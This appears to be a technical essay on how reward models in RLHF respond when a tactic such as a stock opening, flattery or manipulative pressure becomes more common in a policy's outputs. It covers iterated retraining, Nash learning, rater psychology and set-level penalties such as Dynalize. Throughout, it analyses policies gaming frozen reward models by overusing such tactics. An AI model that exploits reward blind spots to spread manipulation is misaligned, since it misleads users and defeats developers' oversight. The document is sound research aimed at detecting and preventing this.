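With $\beta$ at 0.02, prevalence rises from 1% to 43% in one round, because the reward model was fitted at 1% prevalence and keeps rewarding the tactic as it becomes more common. The next reward model has a gap of −0.32, and the tactic nearly disappears. It returns to 13% by the fifth round, reaches 48% in the seventh and then disappears again. Depending on when they stopped, a developer could release a policy that uses the tactic in nearly half of its replies or in none.

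Each round multiplies a small departure from 10% by $1 - 0.0864/\beta$, so departures shrink if $\beta$ is above about 0.043 and grow if it is below. Whether they shrink depends on how far the policy moves between updates, not on how many updates there are, so stopping each round early has the same effect as a stronger penalty. For example, if each round moved the log-odds only a fifth as far, $\beta = 0.02$ would give the same smooth path as $\beta = 0.1$ does with full rounds.

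Real cycles might stop at the low point. In this example, fewer than one reply in a million uses the tactic at that point, so the policy would probably not sample it again and the raters would probably not see it.

A policy could plausibly pick up a habit long before the next batch of labels arrives. The "Okay" habit in Baldo and colleagues' counselling model spread within 200 training steps, whereas Wolf and colleagues retrained their reward model only after 6,000. The comparison is rough because a step does not cover the same amount of training in both set-ups.

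Wolf and colleagues discuss convergence to a "performatively stable" reward model, which stays the same when a developer optimises a policy against it and retrains it on the results. One condition for fast convergence is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. RLHF generally violates this condition. For example, with no KL penalty, moving the gap from 0.001 to −0.001 changes the best prevalence from 100% to zero. A stable reward model can also still be blind to prevalence. If raters ignore prevalence, a reward model with a gap of 0.096 is stable while the policy uses the tactic in every reply.

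A reward model that worked during joint training may fail when reused. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier work in which rewards learned alongside one policy failed to train a new policy from scratch. Its own repaired rewards did train new policies from scratch in three simulated tasks, but in one of them, glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training continued for much longer than the runs used during the repair. The paper therefore advises training new policies for the same number of steps as those runs. Similarly, a small gap measured at one prevalence may not predict the result of a long training run. In the example, a reward model fitted when the tactic's prevalence is 9% has a gap of only 0.0096, but a long run against it without a KL penalty would still raise the prevalence to 100%.

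### Scoring outputs against the policy's own

Nash learning from human feedback builds the current policy into the score, so it does not have to wait for a retrained reward model. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model that takes two outputs and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. In the simplest version, called self-play, an output's score is its average chance of beating another output from the same policy:

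$$s(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,P(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big]$$

The aim is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. The score depends on how common a tactic is, because a common tactic appears in more of the opposing outputs.

Suppose an output with the tactic beats an otherwise equal one without it 52.4% of the time, and outputs that are alike in this respect split evenly. On a given prompt, the scores with and without the tactic are

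$$s_{\text{with}} = 0.5\,p + 0.524\,(1-p), \qquad s_{\text{without}} = 0.476\,p + 0.5\,(1-p)$$

As the tactic spreads from almost no outputs to almost all of them, the score for using it falls from 52.4% to 50%, and the score for omitting it falls from 50% to 47.6%. The tactic's lead is 2.4 percentage points at every $p$, so the prevalence cost is zero. GRPO's comparison with a group average misses how often the tactic is used for the same reason. Munos and colleagues' preferred algorithm draws the opposing output from a blend of the current and original policies, but the lead is 2.4 points against any opponent, so the blend doesn't change the result.

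Calandriello and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty, the solution has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, with the win rate $s$ in place of the reward. Training therefore multiplies the odds of using the tactic by $e^{0.024/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.02, a tactic that starts at 1% rises to 3.2%, compared with 55% under a reward model with the same weight. The rise is smaller because small gaps in preference are about a quarter as large when measured in win probabilities, so dividing $\beta$ by four cancels the difference.

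According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026), later algorithms in this line all optimise the same average win rate. The paper's alternative also accounts for how an output's results vary between opponents, and can give more weight to bad outcomes. But omitting the tactic lowers the chance of winning by exactly 2.4 points against every opponent. Under the paper's risk measures, subtracting a constant from every outcome lowers the overall value by that constant, so the output with the tactic keeps its 2.4-point lead.

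According to Munos and colleagues, one advantage of a preference model is that it depends less than a reward model on which policy wrote its training data, so developers can keep it from one round to the next and add to it. But if raters' preferences change as a tactic spreads, a preference model kept from earlier rounds will still predict the old ones. Developers have to update the preference model themselves, because the method automatically updates only the policy whose responses are used for comparison.

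### When divided preferences produce a mixture

Nash learning does not always produce a single favorite response. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with three responses and three groups of people. Suppose the responses differ only in their opening word, which is "Okay", "Sure" or "Right". The first group always prefers "Sure" to "Okay", the second always prefers "Okay" to "Right", and the third always prefers "Right" to "Sure". Each group splits evenly on every other comparison.

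If the groups are the same size, "Sure" beats "Okay" two thirds of the time, because it wins all of the first group's votes and half of everyone else's. Likewise, "Okay" beats "Right" and "Right" beats "Sure", so the preferences form a cycle. The equilibrium uses each opening a third of the time. If the first group shrinks to 30% and the others grow to 35%, the equilibrium shifts slightly, to 35% "Okay", 35% "Sure" and 30% "Right". A reward model fitted to an even mix of the three openings would give "Okay" the highest score, and a fully optimised policy would then use it every time.

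Here prevalence does affect the reward. With equal groups, suppose that "Okay" opens 80% of replies, while "Sure" and "Right" open 10% each. A reply with "Sure" then scores 62%, against 50% for "Okay", because it mostly faces the opening it tends to beat. As "Sure" spreads, the score for "Right" rises. Simple self-play can keep circling the equilibrium, although Munos and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges in an idealised setting with a KL penalty.

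An ordinary reward model can also respond to prevalence here if someone retrains it. Munos and colleagues show that when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting scores depend on which outputs the policy supplied. In the cycle with equal groups, the three openings get equal scores if they appear equally often in the training pairs. If "Okay" opens 80% of the outputs, "Sure" scores about 0.48 above it and "Right" about 0.48 below. This exception to the rule that unchanged preferences produce an unchanged score depends on a rival that beats the common opening. The raters in the example have not tired of any opening.

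Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* exactly when a mixture arises. If there is no KL penalty and no pair of responses is tied, the equilibrium is a single response if and only if one response beats each of the others by a majority. Any majority is enough, even 52.4%. The equilibrium can be a single response even when some of the responses form a cycle. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote, so the equilibrium always uses the fourth.

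A mixture needs at least three responses, so a choice between just two, using a tactic or omitting it, cannot produce one. Liu and colleagues prove that an overall winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. This suggests that mixtures could be common, since a prompt has a great many possible replies. Their proof assumes that people's rankings are partly random and that no response is overwhelmingly more popular than another.

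But varied replies can still have a feature in common. Suppose that starting any reply with "Okay" raises its chance of beating every possible opponent by 2.4 percentage points. Then the version with "Okay" always scores higher, so no equilibrium uses the version without it. The policy might mix hundreds of different answers to the same question and still start every one with "Okay".

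## Whether raters mark a tactic down after seeing it many times

Retraining can penalise a common tactic only if raters choose it less often as it spreads. The evidence that they do is mixed. People do turn against some overused words and some persuaders, but in the clearest cases they had probably heard others criticise the word, or had caught the persuader being wrong. Repetition alone seems to have a weaker effect.

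### Wariness of "delve"

Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports a smaller experiment than their later one on Llama's vocabulary. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two abstracts for each of 30 scientific papers, one with at least three of 21 words that the model overuses and one with none of them. In half of the pairs, the abstract with overused words had "delve" in its first sentence. The researchers recruited 201 people in India, who each saw five of these pairs mixed with baseline pairs. After exclusions, 607 ratings of the 30 pairs remained.

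Across all 30 pairs, recruits slightly preferred the abstracts without overused words, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.174). The researchers then looked at the "delve" pairs separately. Recruits chose the "delve" version about 42% of the time, significantly less than 50% (p = 0.023). They chose the version with other overused words about 52% of the time, not significantly different from 50%. These shares correspond to reward gaps of about −0.33 and 0.07.

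Juzek and Ward suspect that some recruits already knew "delve" as a sign of AI writing, since people who take online studies tend to be young and interested in technology. Each recruit saw only two or three "delve" abstracts, so any wariness probably came from outside the session. But the separate analysis was not part of the original plan, and forcing ChatGPT to use particular words may have made some abstracts worse. The experiment also has no measurement from before "delve" became common, so the negative gap may not be due to the word's prevalence. The same uncertainty applies to "nuanced", which recruits in Juzek and Ward's later study also seemed to dislike.

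### Writers avoided the words that critics had named

Changes in published writing help separate a word's frequency from its reputation. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million preprints from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" became less common from April 2024, soon after researchers publicly linked such words to ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta argue that the decline began too early to have been caused by the release of GPT-4o in May, which was another group's explanation.

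"Significant", another word that ChatGPT favors, kept getting more common. If frequent exposure were enough to put writers off a word, they should have started avoiding this one too. Geng and Trotta suggest that it is too ordinary to look suspicious, and that fewer people had heard about its link to ChatGPT. The paper that named it had 11 citations, while the two that named "intricate" had 87 and 58. If either explanation is right, writers were probably reacting to a word's reputation, so a policy might overuse an inconspicuous tactic without provoking a reaction.

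*Writing in Symbiosis* (Doshi and Li, 2025) found a broader reversal in style. It measured AI-like style by how much easier a text was to predict for a recent language model than for one trained only on writing from before 2022. During early 2023, this measure rose by 23% in messages on the chat platform Discord and by 15% in computer science preprints. By 2024 it had fallen 18% below its peak on Discord and 12% below its peak in the preprints. Among 2,100 Discord authors, 21% kept a style that was hard for both models to predict, while 18% moved clearly towards the AI-like style.

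Doshi and Li interpret the decline as writers avoiding a stigmatised style. But their study is observational, so changes in the models or in how people used them could have produced the same pattern. Writers also have a motive that raters lack, because they risk looking careless or dishonest if they use "delve".

### A persuader that lost influence

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured how people responded to the same persuader over repeated interactions. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

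On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders. Claude's influence then fell by about one point per question, while the humans' influence did not change significantly. At that rate, Claude's lead would be about four points by the tenth question. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3's influence fell similarly, by 0.8 points per question.

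This looks like fatigue, but the evidence that repetition caused it is mixed. Claude's vocabulary did not become less varied over the quiz, and the share of words reused from earlier messages grew faster for human persuaders. But a later Claude model counted the repetitive rhetorical features in each conversation and found an average of 5.3 for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for humans.

The decline was 1.6 points per question when Claude argued for a wrong answer, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.45 when it argued for the right one. After quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount Claude's arguments after seeing that it was unreliable.

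Like birds that have tasted a mimic, these quiz takers stopped trusting the signal after finding it false. Raters who compare two fluent answers without checking them do not learn to distrust it. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, often preferred replies with broken links. Such raters might keep approving a deceptive tactic no matter how common it becomes.

### Two weeks of the same campaign

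Research on public campaigns has tested repetition more directly. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, Skurka and Keating (2024) varied how many advertisements about distracted driving people saw each day for nearly two weeks. Compared with control messages, the advertisements made people think more about the message and resist it more, but did not increase fatigue or change attitudes.

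The researchers collected 1,416 observations and tested for straight-line and curved changes over time. Only anger changed, rising steadily with exposure. This counts against the idea that people reliably tire of a repeated message, although the tests could have missed other changes. Labelling is also more intensive than watching a few advertisements a day. Growing anger might eventually affect raters' choices, but only in pairs where one reply lacks the tactic.

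### A taste for the familiar

Raters can even favor a tactic because it is familiar. Zhang and colleagues (2025) call raters' preference for conventional text "typicality bias." According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favor responses to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicts raters' judgments perfectly can therefore preserve this bias.

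The prevalence cost depends on where raters' sense of familiarity comes from. If it comes from a lifetime of reading, it adds the same amount to the reward gap however common the tactic is in the policy's outputs, and the prevalence cost is zero. But if raters also get used to the outputs they label, the gap could grow as the tactic spreads. Suppose the gap rises by 0.05 for each unit increase in the tactic's log-odds. When "Okay" spreads from 1% to 60% of replies, its log-odds rise by 5.0 and its gap rises from 0.096 to about 0.35. The prevalence cost is then −0.25, and fresh labels would reinforce the tactic. The findings on typicality bias do not show whether raters adapt this way.

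Raters may also have no considered opinion about a stock opening. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that greetings and acknowledgments often fail to engage real preferences, so people give ratings just to complete the task. It adds that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing language models, cites evidence that the beginning of an answer disproportionately influences preferences. "Okay" is both an acknowledgment and the first word of the reply, so it could affect a label without the rater thinking about it.

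Many developers use language models as judges in place of people. Like a frozen reward model, a fixed judge that sees one pair at a time cannot mark a tactic down for appearing often in other pairs. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether training a model to write more predictably also makes it favor predictable writing as a judge. They followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through successive stages of training. At each stage the models wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories from the other family.

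OLMo-2's stories became 7% to 9% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's about 24% to 25% less, as measured by an untrained model from the other family. When the trained judges were asked which story was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. Because there were only ten writing prompts, the increase could be as large as about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. Training therefore created neither a strong cycle in which predictable writers produce judges that reward predictability nor a reliable dislike of predictable writing.

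Asking these judges to reward originality would not have reliably fixed the problem. When asked which story was more "creative", one Zephyr judge picked a version with the words in scrambled order over the original story 87% of the time.

### How prevalence moves a threshold

Flattery and pressure come in degrees, so raters have to decide how much is too much, and their thresholds can shift with the number of clear cases they see. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, participants began to call some dots blue that they had previously rejected. In later versions, this happened even when researchers asked participants to be consistent and offered a cash bonus for it.

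The effect also appeared in ethical judgements. Participants who reviewed proposals for scientific studies rejected more of the ambiguous ones after clearly unethical proposals became rare.

A spreading tactic becomes more common, so the relevant version of Levari and colleagues' experiment is the one that raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%. As blue dots became more common, participants stopped calling some borderline dots blue. This version had only 22 participants, including those who saw no change in the share of blue dots, and it tested only colors.

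Levari and colleagues did not tell participants whether their answers were correct. Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot experiment with and without feedback after each answer (*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, 2021). Without feedback, participants again called more of the ambiguous dots blue when blue became rare, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue.

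Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are answering "blue" less often and try to compensate. People with feedback can see that more of their mistakes are false alarms (calling a dot blue when it was not), so they become more cautious.

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search tasks, such as finding weapons in luggage scans. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but people's ability to distinguish targets from other items did not change significantly. The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people received feedback after every trial than when they received none.

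The true effect may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results, a possible sign of publication bias. The researchers also had usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Caruso and colleagues note that in recent realistic search tasks, withholding feedback removed the extra caution but did not reliably produce the opposite effect that Levari and colleagues found. The prediction that categories narrow as a tactic spreads is therefore less certain than the effect of feedback.

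### Feedback and paid labelling

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment with 290 workers on a medical labelling platform. The workers looked for a type of cancerous blood cell called a blast. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images showed a blast. The platform mixed these images with test images with known answers. Workers received feedback and competed for prizes on the test images only.

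When 20% of the test images showed blasts, individual workers missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the other cells. When half of the test images showed blasts, workers missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, although the mix of unlabelled images was the same. A third of all the images were test images, so the change also increased the share of blasts among all the images workers saw from 20% to 30%.

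Combining several people's labels may not cancel an error they share. In an earlier laboratory dataset reanalysed by Epping and colleagues, individuals missed 51% of blasts when 10% of images showed one, and majority votes missed even more. In the field experiment, combined yes-or-no labels missed 28% of blasts when feedback matched the true prevalence, and image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%. When workers gave probabilities instead, and the researchers used the test images to correct both individual and combined estimates, the labels missed only about 9%. A reward model trained on raters' flags could similarly learn their thresholds for flagging.

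Feedback may matter mainly because it shows people how common the target is. In the laboratory data, participants received no feedback during the main task, but the researchers told them before each block of images how common blasts would be. False alarms still rose when blasts made up 75% or 90% of the images. Telling raters how common a tactic has become might therefore change their labels even without feedback on each answer.

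### Predictions for manipulative messages

These experiments used dots, faces, research proposals and medical images, so applying their results to manipulative messages is an inference. Without feedback, raters who see more manipulation may start to define it more narrowly. In the extreme case, a rater who always flags 10% of messages could catch every manipulative message when 10% are manipulative, but at most one in six when 60% are. Real raters would probably adjust less, but they would still be less likely to flag borderline flattery as it became more common, which would reduce the penalty for using it.

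Accurate feedback should have the opposite effect. Suppose each message gives an impression of pressure that a rater can score. Scores average 0 for honest messages and 2 for manipulative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If a fraction $p$ of messages is manipulative and both kinds of error are equally bad, a rater makes the fewest mistakes by flagging every message that scores above

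$$t = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The table shows the results for a rater who has learned the true prevalence.

| Share of messages that are manipulative | Threshold | Manipulative messages flagged | Honest messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 89% | 21% |

As manipulation spreads, this rater flags a larger share of manipulative messages, so manipulation has a positive prevalence cost. But the rater also flags more of the honest messages that look similar. At 60% prevalence, it flags more than a fifth of them, much as a blanket penalty on technical vocabulary would penalize real experts. If training then made manipulation rare again, the rater would miss 90% of what remained, which could let manipulation spread again.

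The prediction also depends on which examples raters get feedback on. If a developer keeps the same mix of test messages while manipulation spreads in the policy's outputs, the feedback may keep raters' thresholds roughly steady. The labels would then reflect how common manipulation is in the test set more than how common it is in the outputs.

Feedback also depends on there being a correct answer. A checker can check whether only two seats are left, but there is nothing wrong with a single "Okay". Raters given feedback on individual replies would therefore keep learning that the word is acceptable, however common it becomes.

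A rater's threshold for objecting to a tactic matters most when raters give yes-or-no flags, as InstructGPT's raters did for specific defects. When raters compare two replies, a change in that threshold can affect their choice only if the replies differ in how they use the tactic.

### Which raters could remember a tactic

Raters can react to repetition only after seeing the tactic often enough to notice that it repeats. The table shows how many times raters would see it under four hypothetical arrangements. In the last row, the policy supplies a fifth of the replies, and the tactic appears in 1% of the replies from the other four models.

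| Arrangement | Replies read | Uses seen if prevalence is 1% | Uses seen if prevalence is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh rater: one session of 20 pairs | 40 | 0.4 | 24 |
| Stable pool: ten sessions of 100 pairs each | 2,000 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Daily user: 20 replies from the released model a day for 90 days | 1,800 | 18 | 1,080 |
| Fresh rater: 20 pairs shuffled across five models | 40 | 0.4 | 5 |

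**A stable pool** with long sessions gives raters the best chance to remember the policy's habits. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that longer rating sessions did not reduce data quality, so long sessions seem practical. Suppose raters turn against a tactic after seeing it 40 times. At 60% prevalence, a member of the stable pool would reach that point during the first session, but at 1% prevalence they would not reach it even after all ten sessions. The labels would then score the tactic lower at 60% prevalence than at 1%.

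However, raters' memory of a tactic in this example depends on the total number of times they have seen it, which also grows with time on the job. After 20 sessions, they would have seen even a tactic at 1% prevalence 40 times, and they would mark it down even though it had not become more common. A developer could check for this by giving experienced and new raters the same pairs.

Changes in threshold can also persist between sessions, but perhaps only after feedback. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed decisions by people who classified skin lesions as cancerous or harmless in blocks of 80 images. After a block with feedback, people were more reluctant to report cancer in the next block if the first had contained few cancers, and more willing if it had contained many. The shifts were small to moderate, and the time between blocks, which could be several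 days, made no significant difference. Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next block. This suggests that a fixed pool of raters would not automatically carry changes in threshold from one round to the next, although they might still remember an irritating phrase.

**Fresh raters** in each round have no memory of earlier labelling. They can still tire of a tactic within a session, but in the example they see only 24 uses, so they never reach 40. A tactic's public reputation can also influence their ratings, as it may have for the recruits who saw "delve". They might therefore penalize a notorious phrase but miss a new one that the policy is only starting to overuse.

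Daily users have the same kind of experience as the eventual audience. Geng and Trotta cite evidence that people who often use ChatGPT for writing can accurately recognise AI-generated text, and users' complaints helped to expose OpenAI's goblin habit. But daily users' experience is with the released model, so they would not yet be tired of a habit that emerged only in the latest training run. People can also recognise a style without disliking it, and regular use might make it seem normal.

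Shuffling replies from different models weakens a rater's memory of a tactic because the rater sees it less often. In the example, the tactic appears in 60% of the policy's replies but in only 12.8% of everything the rater reads. Raters who don't know which model wrote a reply also can't connect the repeated uses to one source. If all five models share the habit, however, raters see the tactic about as often as people who read text from several models. That may be the more relevant frequency if people come to distrust the tactic whichever model uses it.

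Shuffling also supplies contrasting pairs when nearly all of one policy's responses use a tactic. Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, might also help. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the method prompts a model to write several responses with their probabilities, then samples from that list. This could bring less typical replies into the comparison, although every response on the list might still begin with "Okay".

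To measure the effect of prevalence directly, researchers could randomly assign raters to read batches with the tactic in either 1% or 60% of replies. Both groups would then judge the same test pairs, in which the two replies differed only in the tactic. If heavy exposure reduced the share of judgements favouring the reply with the tactic from 52.4% to 47.6%, the study would need about 1,700 independent judgements per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. In practice it would need more, because judgements by the same person are not independent. Testing both new and experienced raters, and varying how many replies they read beforehand, would help separate the effect of prevalence from that of total exposure.

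## Evaluators that look at many outputs together

A set-level evaluator reads many of a policy's outputs together, so it can detect or count what they share without relying on a rater's memory. Whether this discourages overuse depends on which outputs the evaluator compares and how the reward changes as a tactic becomes more common.

### Penalties written during training

Dynalize, which Baldo and colleagues introduced in October 2026, keeps the reward model frozen and subtracts penalties from its score during training. Every five training steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 recent outputs, two for each of 16 prompts. Each output comes with its reward-model score and a label showing whether it scored above the average for its prompt. The proposer looks for bad patterns in the above-average outputs, because training is about to reinforce those. It can add one penalty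 per round, and only for a pattern that appears in outputs for at least two prompts.

A smaller model, the judge, then checks every training output against the list of active penalties. The reward becomes

$$r_t(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where $h_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the output contains the $j$-th pattern and 0 if not. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled outputs at a step triggers it.

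Baldo and colleagues trained one model as a counsellor and another as a short-story writer, for 200 steps each. They ran each task once with the reward model alone and once with Dynalize. The earlier example, in which "Okay" rose to about 60% of replies, came from the run without penalties. With Dynalize, the opening spread in the same way until a penalty covered it. At step 47, Dynalize added a penalty for conversational filler that lists "Okay, so" among its examples.

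By the end of training on the reward model alone, the story writer had converged on a theme, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. Habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum where the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

The proposer wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. When the judge checked replies from the policy trained without penalties against the counselling list, more than 90% triggered at least one item, and the average reply triggered more than four. The average under Dynalize was below two.

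### A switch that prevalence turns on

The two-prompt rule makes a penalty more likely for a common tactic. Suppose that outputs are independent and that a share $p$ of them contain the tactic. The chance that at least one of a prompt's two outputs contains it is $q = 1-(1-p)^2$, so the chance that it appears for at least two of the 16 prompts is

$$1-(1-q)^{16}-16\,q\,(1-q)^{15}$$

This chance is about 4% for a tactic at 1% prevalence, 47% at 5% and 84% at 10%. The rule works less well for a habit tied to certain prompts. If the policy always uses the tactic on a tenth of its prompts and never on the rest, the chance is only 49%, even though prevalence is still 10%.

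A rare tactic can still meet the rule eventually, because the proposer runs 40 times in 200 steps. A tactic that stays at 1% throughout has an 80% chance of meeting it at least once. Even then, the proposer has to detect the pattern and select it over others.

Once the penalty is active, its size no longer depends on prevalence. Suppose "Okay" has a reward gap of 0.4. Each use gains 0.4 before the penalty and loses 0.1 after it, whether 5% or 60% of replies open that way. Dynalize therefore creates a prevalence cost in the sense defined earlier, but as a single step of 0.5. If the gap were 0.6, each use would still gain 0.1 after the penalty, and the tactic could keep spreading.

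A switch of this kind also can't hold a tactic at a chosen level. If the penalty eliminates the tactic, the penalty lapses and the original reward returns. In the story run, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and had to be added again at step 45. The most common counselling habits never disappeared, so their penalties stayed on the list to the end. The habits may have persisted because they added more than 0.5 to the reward model's score on some prompts.

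The proposer's instructions exclude some of the habits that motivated the method. The proposer must list only flaws that definitely make a reply worse, leave out neutral style, and describe each flaw so that a judge can apply the description to a single reply. "Okay" qualified because the proposer described it as filler that delays the substance. A compliment that is pleasant in each reply and tiresome only when repeated across many would fit these instructions poorly, however common it became.

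### How much the benchmarks show

Baldo and colleagues measured quality with two outside benchmarks. In MindEval, the policy counsels 50 simulated patients for ten turns each, and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a language model grades 96 stories to produce a score out of 100.

| | Reward model alone, best checkpoint | Reward model alone, steps 150–200 | Dynalize, best checkpoint | Dynalize, steps 150–200 |
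|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, both benchmark scores fell late in training while the reward model's score kept rising. Stopping early would have avoided much of this decline. The best checkpoint trained on the reward model alone was only 0.15 points behind late Dynalize in counselling and 1.9 points behind in stories. But a developer needs a trusted benchmark to run during training to know when to stop.

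MindEval partly measures the fault that Dynalize targets. One of its five criteria is whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure. On that criterion, Dynalize finished 1.14 points ahead of the policy trained without penalties, which accounts for half of its overall lead of 0.45. On the other four criteria, the policy trained without penalties averaged 3.79 at its peak and 3.60 late in training, against 3.89 for late Dynalize. It therefore declined on those criteria too, but by less than in the headline figures.

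The story benchmark has the opposite limitation. Its judge grades each story separately, so it would give a good galactic story the same mark whether or not the other 95 were galactic. The fall in the story score must therefore come from faults visible in single stories, such as padding and sentimental epilogues. Dynalize's higher story score is evidence that its penalties improve individual stories, but it provides little evidence about whether readers benefit when fewer stories share a theme.

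The same language model, GLM 5.2, acted as proposer, simulated patient and MindEval judge, which could have favored Dynalize. Two other judge models rated the same conversations and put Dynalize ahead by 0.46 and 0.64 points, so the choice of judge does not explain the result. But no people rated the final policies. Outsiders could repeat the story experiment, which used a public reward model and public prompts, but not the counselling experiment, because its reward model is proprietary and its training conversations are private.

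### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

Baldo and colleagues also tested two remedies that might have made a separate list of penalties unnecessary. The first was to train on longer conversations, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context, so it could in principle have given a repeated "Okay" a lower score.

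Including the conversation history in the reward model's input did not help enough. With the reward model alone, MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing, much as in single-reply training. Including the repetition in a frozen reward model's input changes its scores only if the model learned from its training data that repetition is bad. The history also leaves out the policy's other conversations.

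Adding Dynalize kept MindEval high in these longer conversations, although the judge penalizes a conversation only once for each kind of fault, however many replies contain it. The reward is the average score of the replies. If a reply scores 0.4 higher with "Okay" in it and the conversation has four replies, the first "Okay" adds 0.1 to the average and incurs a penalty of 0.5. Each further "Okay" adds another 0.1 with no further penalty, so a policy that has already used the word once gains by using it in every reply.

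The second remedy was to retrain the reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs from outputs of their earlier runs and added them to roughly 30,000 original training examples. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and scored high on the old reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. The new reward model was 78.61% accurate on test comparisons, compared with 78.48% for the old one. A policy trained on the new model alone showed the same rise and fall on MindEval.

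The new policy's faults were mostly different from the old one's, but some appeared on both lists, including stacked questions and restating the patient's words before asking anything. One new fault was extreme brevity, such as ending a conversation with "Night." Many of the original penalties targeted padding, so the corrective pairs may have pushed the reward model too far toward brevity.

This is good evidence that one round of corrections does not make a reward model safe to optimise against for long. It is weaker evidence about fresh human feedback, because a rule chose the winner of every new pair. Much like the unchanging gold model in Wolf and colleagues' iterated training, the rule picks a clean reply over a faulty one by the same standard, however common the fault is. Psychologists who had just read hundreds of replies that open with "Okay" might have chosen differently. The experiment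 also did not test repeated updates, because the reward model stayed frozen throughout the new run.

### Learning to tell policy text from human text

A discriminator is a model trained to tell the policy's outputs from human writing, so developers don't have to give it a list of faults. The policy earns more reward for outputs that the discriminator classifies as human. Developers retrain the discriminator alongside the policy, so it can act as the cost player in Zahavy and colleagues' game, repeatedly resetting the reward as the policy's behaviour changes.

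Suppose a feature $z$ appears in a share $\rho(z)$ of human outputs and $\pi(z)$ of the policy's. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both, the best possible estimate of the probability that an output with this feature is human is

$$D^*(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

A common reward is the logarithm of the odds, which simplifies to $\log\big(\rho(z)/\pi(z)\big)$. If 2% of human outputs and 40% of the policy's contain a tactic, an output with the tactic gets $\log(0.02/0.40)$, or about −3.0. An output without it gets $\log(0.98/0.60)$, or about 0.5. The table shows how the reward changes as the policy uses the tactic more often.

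| Policy's prevalence | Reward with the tactic | Reward without it | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | −1.6 | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| 40% | −3.0 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| 90% | −3.8 | 2.3 | −6.1 |

The prevalence cost of spreading from 1% to 40% is 4.2, and it keeps growing beyond that. Dynalize's penalty, by contrast, stops at 0.5.

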